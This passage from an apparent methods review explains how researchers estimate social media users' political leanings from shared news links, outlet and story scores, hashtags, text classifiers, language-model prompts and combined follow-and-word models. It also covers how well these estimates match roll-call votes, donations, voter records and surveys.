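News links allow a different kind of score. If each news outlet d has a leaning s_d, and user i has shared w_id links to it, the user's leaning is the weighted average

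xᵢ = Σ w_id s_d / Σ w_id

where both sums run over all the outlets with a score.

*How Twitter Data Sampling Biases U.S. Voter Behavior Characterizations* (2020) follows the usual steps of extracting the links from each user's tweets, expanding shortened ones, reducing each link to its domain (such as cnn.com), and looking the domain up in a list. Its list has scores for 500 news sources. Each step loses some data. For example, Yang, Xie and Wu could recover the full address for only about 80% of their shortened links.

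*Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) applies the same average to the scores of the news sites each participant visited, instead of sites people shared. It leaves out platforms such as YouTube and Amazon, which host material from across the political spectrum. Lee and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from people to content, and estimated each YouTube video's leaning by averaging the leanings of the first people to tweet it.

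Researchers also have to choose how to weight the outlets a user shares. If a user shares fifty links to one outlet and one link to each of five others, counting every link gives the first outlet about 91% of the weight, while counting each outlet once gives it about 17%.

### Where the outlet scores come from

Researchers take outlet scores from three main sources. One is Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), who scored outlets by the self-declared politics of the American Facebook users who shared them. This avoids guessing anyone's politics, but people who state their politics in a profile are probably more partisan than those who leave the field blank.

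A second option is to find out sharers' politics from public records. Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, scored web domains by comparing the fractions of registered Republicans and registered Democrats who shared them on Twitter. They left out domains with fewer than 50 shares. Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, extended the idea to more than 129,000 domains, using about 1.5 million Twitter users matched to voter records. They score a domain as

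P = (r/R − d/D) / (r/R + d/D)

where r and d are the numbers of Republicans and Democrats who shared the domain, and R and D are the numbers who shared any domain at all. A domain that only Democrats share scores −1.

Dividing by R and D corrects for unequal party sizes. Suppose a sample has 20,000 Republicans and 40,000 Democrats, and 1,000 of the Republicans and 3,000 of the Democrats share a site. The rates are 5% and 7.5%, so the site scores −0.2. Without the correction, the score would be −0.5, mostly because the sample has more Democrats. The actual score of cnn.com is −0.132, which means Democrats were about 1.3 times as likely as Republicans to share it.

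Yang, Goel and colleagues caution that 0 on this scale does not necessarily mean politically neutral. One reason is that Democrats in their data shared more domains than Republicans, an average of 74.9 different domains compared with 54.5. Even if users picked domains regardless of politics, Democrats would be more likely to share a little-known site, so it would score about −0.16, which is further left than cnn.com. The effect is weaker for sites that a large share of users link to at some point.

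The third option is to have people judge what an outlet publishes. Rating organisations such as AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check assign labels, and researchers turn the labels into numbers. *The echo chamber effect on social media* (Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) uses such labels. Yang, Goel and colleagues assigned the seven Media Bias/Fact Check labels the values −1, −0.66, −0.33, 0, +0.33, +0.66 and +1. The equal steps are an assumption, because the labels don't show that "left" is as far from "centre-left" as "centre-left" is from "centre". Yang, Xie and Wu add that small editorial teams do the rating, so the process is hard to inspect or scale up and open to the raters' own biases.

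Audience scores have the opposite weakness, because an outlet's audience can reflect its reputation more than its content. If Republicans avoid a newspaper they have heard is left-wing, its audience will lean left whatever it prints.

Yang, Goel and colleagues compared their outlet scores with several other sets. Their ranking correlated at 0.94 with the ranking by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, which is also based on who shares what, at 0.77 with Media Bias/Fact Check, and at 0.74 with AllSides. Whether people's politics are taken from their own declarations or from voter records therefore seems to matter less than whether outlets are scored by audience or by content. These are rank correlations, so two sets could correlate perfectly and still give the same outlet quite different scores.

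Suppose Nadia has shared ten news links. In the table below, the audience scores in the first two rows are the *DomainDemo* scores of cnn.com and of news9.com, a local news site in Oklahoma. The other entries are invented.

| Outlet | Links | Audience score | Rating-site label | Label as a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National news site | 5 | −0.13 | Centre-left | −0.33 |
| Local news site | 3 | +0.30 | Centre | 0 |
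| Conservative magazine | 2 | +0.62 | Centre-right | +0.33 |
| **Nadia's leaning** | | **+0.15** | | **−0.10** |

Nadia's score shifts by 0.25 and changes sign. If a friend of hers shares only the conservative magazine, the friend scores +0.62 with audience scores and +0.33 with labels. The leaning difference between them is almost the same, 0.47 with audience scores and 0.43 with labels, but their tie is cross-cutting only with labels, because only labels place them on opposite sides.

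Eady and colleagues (2025) avoid a fixed list by estimating the positions of politicians, ordinary users and news outlets together, from who shares what. The outlets' positions come from the same data as the users', so the method needs no outside ratings but also lacks an independent check.

### Too few links, and too much averaging

Most users share few political links, and a score based on a handful is noisy. If the scores of the outlets a person links to have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the links are roughly independent, their average has a standard error of 0.4/√4 = 0.2 for four links and 0.04 for a hundred. Many links also lead to sites without a score. In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, the list of scored sites covered 2,584 of 11,902 news sites, and the alternative lists covered fewer.

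Requiring a minimum number of links reduces noise but leaves a sample of unusually active people. A similar problem can arise before any scoring. *How Twitter Data Sampling Biases U.S. Voter Behavior Characterizations* finds that samples that favor more active accounts can badly misrepresent the political make-up of Twitter.

Averaging also pulls people's scores towards the middle, much as following politicians on both sides does. Someone who shares five links to an outlet at −0.8 and five to one at +0.8 gets a score of 0, the same as someone who shares ten links to a wire service at 0. Reporting the spread of each user's links alongside the average would at least distinguish the two.

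Users who don't mix news from left and right can also score near the centre, because an outlet's audience score is an average over everyone who shares it and is therefore less extreme than its most partisan sharers. A lifelong Democrat who links only to cnn.com, for example, scores −0.13. Scores based on news links therefore tend to span a narrower range than scores based on party, and a gap of 0.3 between two people may represent a large political difference.

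### Outlets, stories and topics

Outlet averages treat every link to the same outlet alike. Green, McCabe and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Curation Bubbles* by scoring individual stories. They used political links shared in 2017 and 2018 by American Twitter users who had been matched to voter records, and gave each story the average estimated partisanship of its shares. They left out quote tweets, where earlier research had found most hostile sharing.

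An outlet may have a moderate score because Democrats and Republicans share the same stories at similar rates, or because they share different stories from it. Green and colleagues often found the second pattern. The *Wall Street Journal* scored −0.34, slightly to the right of the average of −0.39 for all political sharing in the sample. Its most Republican stories were mostly conservative opinion pieces, while its most Democratic stories were news reports good for Democrats or bad for Republicans.

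More partisan outlets had more consistent audiences from story to story. The *New York Times* scored −0.59, and only 5% of its stories had an audience that differed from this score by more than 0.1 after allowing for chance. One exception, an editorial denouncing the shooting of the Republican congressman Steve Scalise, scored +0.25.

Scoring stories instead of outlets can change a user's estimated leaning. Among users rated unlikely to be Democrats in the voter data, 28% shared political links that averaged to the right of 0 under outlet scores, compared with 39.1% under story scores. The share with an average beyond +0.5 rose from 1.5% to 7.3%. Some of these users shared right-leaning stories from outlets with left-leaning audiences, so outlet scores had made them look more moderate.

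Some of this shift may be automatic. A story's score includes the politics of everyone who shared it, so if only ten people did, each supplies a tenth of the score. A user's average will therefore move towards their own politics unless the researcher leaves out that user's own share when scoring them.

Green and colleagues provide better evidence that story scores reflect content. They had coders judge which party's supporters 1,000 stories would appeal to, and the judgements correlated at 0.75 with the story scores and 0.55 with the outlet scores. They deliberately favoured stories with large gaps between the two scores when choosing the sample, so the story scores' advantage would probably be smaller for a typical story.

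Gaisbauer and colleagues studied stories, outlets and topics together in Germany. They collected about 500,000 tweets with links to 26 news outlets in March 2023. They could place users on the left–right and anti-elite axes described earlier only if those users followed enough MPs, and such users shared only about 60% of the links.

The spread of an outlet's audience doesn't show whether different camps share the same articles. People on both sides of the anti-elite axis shared focus.de, a mainstream news site, but they rarely shared the same articles. Users who shared a report about low water in the Rhine were mostly in the centre or on the left, while those who shared criticism of a government heating law were mostly on the right, many of them near the AfD. By contrast, both left-wing and right-wing users shared individual articles from the alternative site nachdenkseiten.de.

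Gaisbauer and colleagues collected the text of about 60,000 articles. An algorithm sorted them into 220 topics, which two of the researchers grouped into 12 broader subjects. Users who shared focus.de and those who shared the newspaper site welt.de had almost the same average position. But left-of-centre users did more of the sharing of focus.de's environmental coverage, while right-wing, EU-sceptical users did most of the sharing of welt.de's. Even within the subject of climate and the environment, stories about extreme weather circulated mainly on the left and stories about the protest group Last Generation mainly on the right.

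These selected examples from one month in one country show that outlet scores can hide such differences, but not how often they do. The topic results also depend on which articles were free to read. Gaisbauer and colleagues could match text to 60% of the shares of welt.de and more than 95% of those of focus.de.

In a study of ties, outlet scores can make opponents look like allies. If one user shares only focus.de's environmental reports and another shares only its attacks on the heating law, the leaning difference between them is 0. Scoring each story separately could distinguish the two users, but most stories have too few shares to score reliably. One compromise is to start from the outlet's score and move towards the story's own score as the story gets more shares.

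## Leanings inferred from what people write, alone or combined with their ties

Many people who follow no politicians and share no news still write posts or a profile description, so text-based methods can estimate leanings for users whom the other methods miss. Text can also show whether someone mentions a senator in support or opposition, whereas a follow alone doesn't distinguish supporters from opponents. But it is difficult to infer a writer's own leaning from their words.

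### Keywords and hashtags

The simplest method is to search profiles for political words. *Quantifying Search Bias* (2017) describes a search for American Twitter users with fewer than 1,000 followers whose profiles contained words such as "democrat", "progressive", "conservative" or "tea party". The researchers then had to read every profile, because some people name the parties only to reject them. They kept 426 Democrats and 675 Republicans.

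Most people don't state their politics in their profile. *An Early Look at the Parler Online Social Network* (2021) covers 13.25 million profiles on Parler, a platform popular with American conservatives. Only about 1.2% contained the word "conservative", and about 1% contained "Trump". A keyword search would therefore miss nearly everyone, and the people it found would probably be more politically committed than the rest.

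Labelling people by their profile hashtags may also miss more people on one side. Lee and colleagues, who used profile hashtags to choose the seeds for label spreading, found about four conservatives for every liberal. On gun control, for example, 2,065 users had one of 35 right-leaning hashtags in their profile and 552 had one of 25 left-leaning ones. Perhaps more conservatives were discussing the topic, conservatives may be more likely to use profile hashtags, or the list may have covered the right better. It is impossible to tell which from the counts alone.

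Researchers can classify more people by using the hashtags in their posts. *Influence of NaMo App on Twitter* (2021) assigned Indian users to parties by their names and profiles where possible, and used hashtags for the remaining 5,320. The researchers labelled 600 hashtags from the 2019 election campaign as for or against the BJP or Congress, the two largest parties. They then dropped users with too few labelled hashtags, which left 3,920. Labelling support and opposition separately is sensible in a country with many parties, since someone who attacks the BJP may not support Congress.

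A hashtag's leaning isn't always obvious from its wording. *Detecting Political Biases of Named Entities and Hashtags on Twitter* (2022) estimated leanings from the tweets of American politicians in 2019 and 2020. #trumpcare was one of the most liberal hashtags, presumably because Democrats used it to attack Trump's health policy. #va10 and #wa04, which refer to congressional districts, were among the most conservative. A resident who tweets #va10 about a road closure would get a right-leaning score, even though a district number isn't conservative in itself. Conover and colleagues excluded hashtags with ambiguous or very broad meanings, which avoids some of these errors but leaves fewer users to score.

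### Text classifiers

A supervised classifier estimates from labelled texts how strongly each feature of a text indicates a left or right leaning. A simple version gives each word in a text a weight, called TF-IDF, that is higher if the word is frequent in that text and rare in others. Logistic regression then multiplies each weight by a number estimated from the labelled texts, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the author leans right. Newer classifiers start from a language model trained on large amounts of text, so they can also use word order and context.

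These classifiers often fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, tested several on 12 American datasets of news articles, tweets, podcast descriptions and political statements. They scored each with the F1 measure, which drops when a classifier gives a label to the wrong texts or misses texts that should have it. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing among left, centre and right scores about 0.33.

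They first trained a model called POLITICS on one dataset at a time. For the seven datasets that included centrist texts, it averaged 0.81 on new texts from the same dataset but only 0.46 on the other datasets. Training on a mixture of datasets helped. A tuned version trained on all but one dataset averaged 0.64 on the one left out, still below the 0.85 it scored on the datasets it was trained on.

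One likely reason is that a classifier can recognise a text's source instead of its politics. Most of the news articles were labelled with their outlet's rating, so house style could be enough to predict the label. The podcast descriptions look like an extreme case. After training on 2,000 of them, POLITICS scored 0.995 on other podcast descriptions but 0.625 on other datasets, where guessing between left and right would score about 0.5. The high score may be due to descriptions of the same show resembling one another.

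The same problem affects classifiers of people. Volf and Simko cite a test by Cohen and Ruths in which accuracy was above 90% for politicians and politically vocal users but barely 65% for ordinary users, who are the subject of most social-network studies.

A left–right classifier assigns a leaning even to non-political text, such as a recipe. Volf and Simko found a milder form of this problem in a large news dataset in which every article had a political label. Their best filter for non-political text marked about two-thirds of the articles as non-political, and most of the individual examples they read were marked correctly. In a broader test, the filter was correct for about 90% of texts. But it only detects whether politics is the main topic, so a neutral encyclopaedia entry on abortion law would pass through the filter and still get a leaning.

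Fagni and Cresci (2022), in *Fine-Grained Prediction of Political Leaning on Social Media with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, predict the leanings of Italian Twitter users without needing thousands of labelled texts. They use a neural network to summarise each user's posts as a list of numbers, place users with similar lists close together on a map, divide the map into clusters, and label each cluster using the known accounts in it. The F1 score was 0.43 for choosing among eight classes and 0.77 for three broader camps, compared with at most 0.35 and 0.71 for other methods that don't train on labelled texts. The method suits a country with several parties, but it assigns people to groups and does not give distances between them.

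*Ideological Scaling of Social Media Users* estimates citizens' positions on an ideological scale from how far they adopt the vocabulary of politicians. It reports that older methods for placing texts on a scale don't produce meaningful results on short, informal posts.

### Large language models

A large language model can label posts without task-specific training. The researcher can give it an instruction alone (zero-shot prompting) or add some labelled examples (few-shot prompting). *Whose Side Are You On?* (2025) chooses examples to suit each text and reports better estimates than with the instruction alone.

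Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested whether a model could infer people's politics even from posts about other topics. They used two groups of Americans:

- **Debate.org:** 1,776 self-described Republicans and 1,735 self-described Democrats, who had written 22,265 arguments on a debating site.
- **Reddit:** 1,000 users from the forum r/Conservative and 1,000 from r/democrats, chosen from those whose comments had a non-negative average score there. The researchers collected up to 100 recent comments from each user, left out those posted in the two forums themselves, and joined each user's comments in the same forum into one text.

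They asked GPT-4o and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B to label each text's author as closer to the Republicans or the Democrats, and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. They then combined the answers for each user in three ways. Suppose a model labels one of a user's texts Republican with confidence 5 and two others Democratic with confidence 2. A majority vote labels the user a Democrat. A confidence-weighted average gives the Republicans 5/9 of the weight, so it labels the user a Republican. The third method takes a majority vote among only the most confident answers. Here that leaves only the Republican answer, so the user is again labeled a Republican.

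The third method usually worked best. The table shows GPT-4o's F1 scores, where guessing would give about 0.5.

| Source and topic | From a single text | For each user, from the most confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| Debate.org, politics | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Debate.org, other topics | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Reddit, politics | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Reddit, other topics | 0.61 | 0.80 |

Stray political remarks do not fully explain the scores for other topics. After Lee, Kim and colleagues used a classifier to remove texts that looked political, GPT-4o still scored 0.67 on Debate.org and 0.72 on Reddit for the half of the users they tested.

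On single non-political texts from Debate.org, however, GPT-4o did about as well as logistic regression with TF-IDF weights (0.619 versus 0.612). It had an advantage mainly when the researchers combined several texts by the same person. Both language models date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better.

This test doesn't measure how the models treat moderates, because it had no category for them. The Reddit users came from partisan forums, and the Debate.org users had all chosen one of the two main parties. A low-confidence answer doesn't identify a moderate either, since a strong partisan who writes only about guitar strings would probably get one too. If a researcher turned the confidence-weighted average into a leaning score, that partisan could score near 0 for lack of evidence.

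A prompt can instead allow answers besides left and right. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) used such a prompt to have GPT-4o label 168,591 posts by AI agents on a social network, each containing at least one of 253 political terms. Human annotators settled the unclear cases. The study classed 102,310 posts, or 61%, as unrelated to politics and another 7,106 as moderate. A forced choice would have labeled all of these posts left or right. The percentages may not carry over to posts by people, but the result shows that political keywords can be a poor filter.

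*Semantic Scaling* (2024) uses a language model to label the opinions in each user's tweets, then estimates the user's positions from those labels, much as an ideal-point model does from votes. It estimates one position for policy views and another for feelings about politicians and political groups. Separating them is useful because someone who despises Republican politicians may still share their views on taxes.

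### Topic, irony and group stereotypes

How much a text reveals about its writer's political leaning depends partly on its topic. In the study by Lee, Kim and colleagues, Debate.org texts about religion were almost as informative as texts about politics, with an F1 score of 0.74, and texts about science reached 0.70. Texts about sports, music, fashion and films were less informative. Two people with the same views can therefore get different scores if one writes about abortion and the other about football.

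Irony and quotation cause a different kind of error. Someone who writes "another tax cut for yacht owners, just what we needed" probably opposes the cut, but a method that only counts words will miss this. A line pasted from a speech also contains the same words whether the person is mocking it or applauding it. The surrounding posts may make the meaning clear, which is one reason to score a person's posts together.

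A model may also infer someone's politics from a stereotype about people like them. Suppose 70% of the people who post about electric cars are Democrats and the rest are Republicans. A model that labels them all Democrats from this interest alone is right 70% of the time, but it mislabels every Republican. If these people follow one another at random, about 42% of their ties join a Democrat to a Republican, but with the model's labels none of them would. A model can therefore label most people in a group correctly and still miss all the disagreement between them.

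Some evidence suggests that models do this. GPT-4o's confidence was higher for texts that contained terms such as "Tesla" or "Taylor Swift", and Democrats in the Reddit sample used "Taylor Swift" disproportionately. But its confidence was also high for texts containing "abortion" or "minimum wage", which both sides used at similar rates, so it seems to have relied on context as well. Lee, Kim and colleagues caution that they can't fully separate the effect of a user's text from that of associations the models learned in training.

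In *POLAR*, Bento and colleagues (2026) show how to measure an individual's language without averaging over a group. They train a language model to represent each author as a point among the words, then measure whether the point is closer to one list of terms, such as those about "gun safety", or to another, such as those about "gun rights". To estimate how large a difference could arise by chance, they randomly reassign the terms to the two lists 2,000 times. They tested the method on automated accounts and an extremist forum, so how well it would estimate ordinary political leanings is unclear. Quotations could still distort the estimates, because the method measures which words an author's language resembles.

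### Profiling as a privacy harm

The same methods let companies, campaigns or governments estimate the politics of people who never disclosed them. Lee, Kim and colleagues consider this a serious privacy risk and warn in particular about political micro-targeting, in which campaigns tailor messages to narrow groups of voters. Avoiding politics online only partly protects people, because their posts about health or religion can be enough to infer their leanings. Earlier methods required training data and some expertise, but a language model requires only a prompt.

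An F1 score of about 0.7 is low for a claim about any one person, but a campaign can tolerate many errors and focus on the people with the highest-confidence predictions. Wrong guesses can also do harm if someone treats them as facts. Lee, Kim and colleagues published their method because they judged that the benefits, including public awareness of the risk, outweighed the dangers. They used public posts and did not share personal identifiers.

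### Factorising ties and news sources together

Lahoti and colleagues combine ties between users with the news sources they link to, rather than with the wording of their posts. They start with two tables, A and C. Table A has a row and a column for every user, and each cell gives the strength of the tie between two users. Table C has a row for every user and a column for every news source, and each cell gives the number of times the user shared the source. In the version that worked best, the strength of a tie is the number of accounts both users follow, and a source is a web domain.

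The method approximates both tables with the same description of the users:

A ≈ U Hᵤ Uᵀ and C ≈ U Hₛ Vᵀ

U gives every user two numbers, which measure how strongly they belong to a liberal group and a conservative group. V does the same for news sources. Hᵤ and Hₛ are small two-by-two tables that describe how the groups connect. Because U appears in both approximations, a user's numbers have to fit their ties and their news sources at the same time. Lahoti and colleagues choose all four tables to minimise

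‖A − U Hᵤ Uᵀ‖² + ‖C − U Hₛ Vᵀ‖² + α tr(Uᵀ Lᵤ U) + β tr(Vᵀ Lₛ V)

The first two terms add up the squared errors in the two approximations. The third term penalizes giving different numbers to users who share similar sources, and the fourth does the same for sources with similar sharers. (tr is the sum of a table's diagonal, and each L is a table built from these similarities.) The constants α and β set the size of the penalties. No entry in any of the four tables may be negative, and U and V must also satisfy UᵀU = VᵀV = I, which keeps the two groups distinct.

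If a user's two numbers are x for the liberal group and y for the conservative one, their leaning is arctan(y/x)/(π/2). This runs from 0 to 1, so doubling it and subtracting 1 gives the scale from −1 to +1. Users at (0.03, 0.01) and (0.3, 0.1) both score −0.59. The distance from (0, 0) represents popularity, which doesn't affect the leaning score.

The constraints make moderate users hard to score. If U has no negative entries and its two columns are exactly orthogonal, as UᵀU = I requires, no user can have a positive number in both columns, so everyone would score exactly −1 or +1. Intermediate scores can appear only because the algorithm satisfies the constraint approximately, so a user's distance from the centre may partly reflect that approximation. Lahoti and colleagues note that neutral users and sources are harder to identify than those at the extremes.

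They tested the method on 6,391 users who had tweeted about gun control, abortion and Obamacare, and compared its scores with the follow-based scores of Barberá, Jost and colleagues. The correlation was 0.904 for the joint method, 0.912 for a similar method that used only ties, and 0.756 for one that used only shared sources. Adding the news sources didn't improve the users' scores by this standard, although a standard based on follows favours methods that use ties. When the scores were instead compared with the average leaning of the sources a user shared, the joint method did best, at 0.772 against 0.744 and 0.715 for the other two.

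The gain was clearer for the news sources, whose scores correlated at 0.827 with published ones, compared with about 0.75 for the two simpler methods. The penalties contributed little. Without them, the users' results were the same to three decimal places and the correlation for sources fell to 0.813.

### Combining follows and words

*Enhancing joint ideal point estimation strategies with Twitter social networks and text data* (Shen, Bail and Volfovsky, *Network Science*, 28 May 2026) combines follows with the words people use to estimate political leanings. It covers 933 political accounts, including those of journalists and commentators, and 1,176 ordinary users who had reported their party in an earlier experiment.

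One motive for using text was that follow-based scores can shift when audiences change. Between 2015 and 2022, the estimated positions of Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton moved about halfway towards 0. Shen and colleagues attribute this to a broader mix of followers, not to a change in the politicians' views.

Their method has five steps:

1. For every pair of users, count the political accounts that both follow. In a second table, count the words that both have used at least once. Each user also counts as a pair with themselves.
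2. Normalise each table by dividing every count by the square root of the product of the two users' row totals. This stops very active users and very common words from dominating.
3. Add the two tables together. Shen and colleagues weight them equally, but a researcher could multiply the word table by a constant λ. With λ = 0, the method reduces to correspondence analysis.
4. Find the eigenvectors of the combined table. An eigenvector gives each user a number, chosen so that multiplying the table by the whole list only stretches or shrinks the list. The first eigenvector mostly reflects how active users are. The second captures the strongest remaining contrast, and this becomes the leaning.
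5. Rescale the numbers to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with Republicans on the positive side.

A small invented example shows what the words can add.

| User | Follows | Words used | Score from follows | Score from follows and words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | President, left-wing senator | strike | −1.00 | −1.11 |
| Mira | President, left-wing senator | strike, bipartisan | −1.00 | −0.88 |
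| Omar | President, right-wing senator | border, bipartisan | +1.00 | +0.88 |
| Pia | President, right-wing senator | border | +1.00 | +1.11 |

Leo and Mira follow the same accounts, so follows alone can't separate them. Mira and Omar both use the word "bipartisan", which moves Mira's estimated leaning towards the centre. This improves the estimate if the word reflects moderate views, but not if Mira used it to ridicule the idea.

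With the real political accounts, the combined method separated Democrats from Republicans more clearly than either follows or word patterns alone. It also moved figures such as Clinton and Tucker Carlson further from the centre, which agrees with their reputations. But clear separation between parties is an imperfect test, because a method that gave every Democrat −1 and every Republican +1 would separate the parties perfectly while removing all differences within them.

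Shen and colleagues also ran a simulation with known positions, which they drew for 100 users from a uniform distribution. They then generated up to ten tables of yes-or-no behaviour, in which each entry depended on the user's position, a property of the item and random noise, much as a follow depends on the user, the politician and chance. They turned each table into pairwise similarities, added these up, and used the second eigenvector as the estimated positions. Estimates from one table were noisy but informative, and adding more tables brought them closer to the true positions and better preserved the order of the 25 most extreme users.

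The real data had only two tables, so the gain from ten tables may overstate the benefit of combining follows and words. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the uniform distribution also lacks the two clusters common in real political data.

### The assumption of one hidden dimension

A more basic limitation is that every table in the simulation depends on the same hidden position. Combining signals into one leaning assumes the same of real behaviour. Shen and colleagues also assume that a user's follows reveal nothing more about their words once the user's position is known. If so, the random errors in the two signals tend to cancel out.

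Both assumptions can fail. Farmers may follow senators from farming states and write about crop prices. The two signals then agree partly because both reflect farming, so adding them strengthens the wrong dimension. In another population, follows might reflect party while words mostly reflect age. The second eigenvector could then reflect a blend of party and age, or whichever produces the stronger contrast.

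Choosing weights carefully, as Gu and colleagues do for links, has limited benefit, because a signal that fits the shared positions well may still measure something other than political leaning. *Estimating Spatial Preferences from Votes and Text* (Kim, Londregan and Ratkovic, 2018) combines legislators' speeches with their recorded votes, which tie the scale to political decisions, but ordinary users have no such voting record.

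A researcher can check whether the signals agree before combining them. Shen and colleagues compared the political accounts' similarity in language with their similarity in audience, and found that the two matched best for moderate accounts and less well for extreme ones. The assumption of a single dimension therefore looks weakest at the extremes, where the combined method is supposed to help most.

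## How well the estimates match surveys, voter records and self-descriptions

Two signals from the same platform can agree because both reflect age, place or occupation, so their agreement doesn't prove that either measures politics. A stronger test compares the estimates with data the method didn't use, such as legislators' votes, campaign donations, party registration, survey answers or self-descriptions.

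Most of the comparisons in the table come from studies described earlier. In addition, *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter* (Cohen and Ruths, 2013) tested whether a classifier works as well on ordinary users as on politicians, and *Gendered Divides in Online Discussions about Reproductive Rights* (2025) compared retweet-based scores with follow-based ones. Purity is the share of accounts on their group's majority side.

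| Study | Signal | Compared with | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barberá | Follows | Roll-call votes | 231 members of Congress | Correlation 0.941 (House), 0.954 (Senate); 0.546 among Republicans, 0.610 among Democrats |
| Barberá | Follows | Donation-based scores | 2,707 donors | Correlation 0.80 |
| Barberá | Follows | Party registration | 2,462 Ohio voters | Most Republicans to the right of most Democrats |
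| Shen and colleagues | Follows | Party stated in a survey | Participants in an earlier experiment | Wrong side for 18% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans |
| Conover and colleagues | Retweet groups | Human reading of tweets | 1,000 users | Left group 80.1% left, right group 93.4% right; 87.3% correct overall |
| Cohen and Ruths | Words, hashtags and activity | Known, declared or hand-labelled party | 397 politicians, 1,837 declared partisans, 262 ordinary users | Accuracy 91%, 84% and 68% |
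| Lahoti and colleagues | Shared follows and news sources | Follow-based scores | 6,391 users | Purity 0.925, correlation 0.904 |
| Lahoti and colleagues | Shared follows and news sources | Published outlet scores | News outlets | Purity 0.826, correlation 0.827 |
| *Gendered Divides in Online Discussions about Reproductive Rights* | Retweets | Follow-based scores | 32,000 users | Correlation 0.91 |

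These results aren't directly comparable. Accuracy and purity only measure whether accounts are placed on the correct side, and guessing would get about half of them right. Follow-based scores are themselves estimates, so comparing against them can't reveal errors that both methods share.

### Telling sides apart and ranking people within a side

Barberá compared legislators' follow-based positions with DW-NOMINATE, a widely used score calculated from roll-call votes. The correlations across the whole House and Senate look close to perfect, but they drop sharply within each party. Another set of vote-based scores gave a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.542 among Republicans and 0.675 among Democrats.

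The drop occurs because the overall correlation depends heavily on the gap between the parties. Suppose two parties have equally many legislators, and on both measures the scores within each party have a standard deviation of 1 and the party averages are 2m apart. If the correlation within each party is r, the correlation across all legislators is

(m² + r) / (m² + 1)

With m = 2.5, the party averages are five standard deviations apart, and a within-party correlation of 0.6 produces an overall correlation of 0.94. Even if r is 0, meaning that follows give no information about who is more moderate within a party, the overall correlation is 0.86. A party label alone, coded −1 for every Democrat and +1 for every Republican, would correlate with the vote-based scores at 0.93. In this example, looking up each legislator's party would produce almost as high a correlation as estimating positions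 from thousands of users' follows.

The within-party figures are therefore the more demanding test. If the scores within each party roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.546 means that scores based on follows and scores based on votes rank two randomly chosen Republicans in the same order about 68% of the time. The figure for Democrats is about 71%, and chance would give 50%. Some of the disagreement may arise because party leaders press members to vote together, which can hide differences that followers notice.

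Rankings within a side are probably less accurate for ordinary users than for legislators. Barberá estimated the legislators' positions from the follow decisions of 10,000 users, but an ordinary user may follow only three of the 318 reference accounts. The table has no within-party correlation for ordinary users. The evidence can support placing one user on the left and another on the right, but it is much weaker for judging which of two left-leaning users is further left.

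### Donors, registered voters and survey participants

Barberá also linked Twitter accounts to public records by name and place. Of the 2,707 matched donors, 1,649 were to the left of the median voter on the follow-based scale, and 98% of these gave to Democratic candidates. Of the 1,058 on the right, 90% gave to Republicans. Follows therefore predicted the party correctly for about 95% of donors. But donors are an easy test, because they are likely to have clearer loyalties than most users.

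The Ohio comparison used each voter's current party registration and registration history since 2000, and did not produce a single accuracy figure. People who had registered as Democrats at least five more times than as Republicans had much more liberal estimated positions than those who had registered more often as Republicans. Profile descriptions gave a similar ordering. Users who called themselves conservative or Republican were to the right of self-described moderates and independents, who were to the right of self-described liberals and Democrats, though the groups overlapped somewhat.

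Barberá's state-level results look stronger than the individual ones, but errors about individuals tend to cancel out within a state, so a method can match state opinion well and still misplace many people. The position of the median Twitter user in each state correlated at 0.876 with a survey-based measure of liberal opinion and at 0.785 with Barack Obama's 2012 vote share.

Shen and colleagues compared follow-based scores with the party that participants had stated in a survey. Most participants whose scores fell on the wrong side of 0 for their party had described themselves as moderate or weak partisans. Errors were more common among Democrats, and Shen and colleagues suggest this is because more Democrats follow politicians they disagree with. Using politicians' positions from 2015 probably contributed too, since a number of Democrats moved from the right of 0 to the left when the researchers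 switched to positions from 2022.

The outside records also contain errors. To build their voter panel, Yang and colleagues accepted a match only if a name was unique within a city or state in both the voter file and the Twitter data. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025) used a similar rule and linked nearly a million accounts after dropping any account that matched several voters and any voter who matched several accounts. Some matches will still be wrong, for example when an account belongs to an unregistered person with the same name as a voter. If 6% of matches are wrong, and the wrongly matched voters are equally likely to belong to either party, a perfect method would appear to misclassify 3% of users. Both rules also exclude people who use a pseudonym and many people with common names.

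Party registration is self-reported, and Yang and colleagues cite evidence that it agrees well with survey answers. But they treat it as missing in 20 states and use it only as a secondary measure. Their main measure is an estimate of each voter's party from the data company TargetSmart. Checking Twitter scores against such estimates partly means comparing one model's output with another's.

### Accuracy for ordinary users

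Politicians and declared partisans are easy to label, so researchers often use them to test classifiers. Cohen and Ruths set out to measure how much this inflates reported accuracy. In May 2012 they collected up to 1,000 recent tweets from each user in three groups: federal politicians and state governors, users who named a party or ideology in their profile, and users who discussed politics without declaring a side.

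The undeclared users were the hardest to find. Cohen and Ruths started with 10,000 American users whose profiles contained no party names or partisan hashtags, and collected up to ten political tweets from each. They searched for tweets with hashtags that politicians of both parties used about equally, because partisan hashtags would have selected the users who were easiest to classify. Five paid online workers then read each user's tweets, and Cohen and Ruths kept the user only if at least three agreed on a party, which left about 3% of the original 10,000.

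Accuracy fell from 91% for politicians to 68% for undeclared users. (The "barely 65%" mentioned earlier comes from the paper's summary.) The 68% is only about 8 percentage points better than labelling every undeclared user a Democrat, which would have been right 60% of the time because 157 of the 262 were Democrats.

One reason is that undeclared users on the two sides wrote about similar things. The topics typical of Republicans and Democrats overlapped by 37% among politicians and by 61% among undeclared users. Politicians also relied more on hashtags that clearly belonged to one side.

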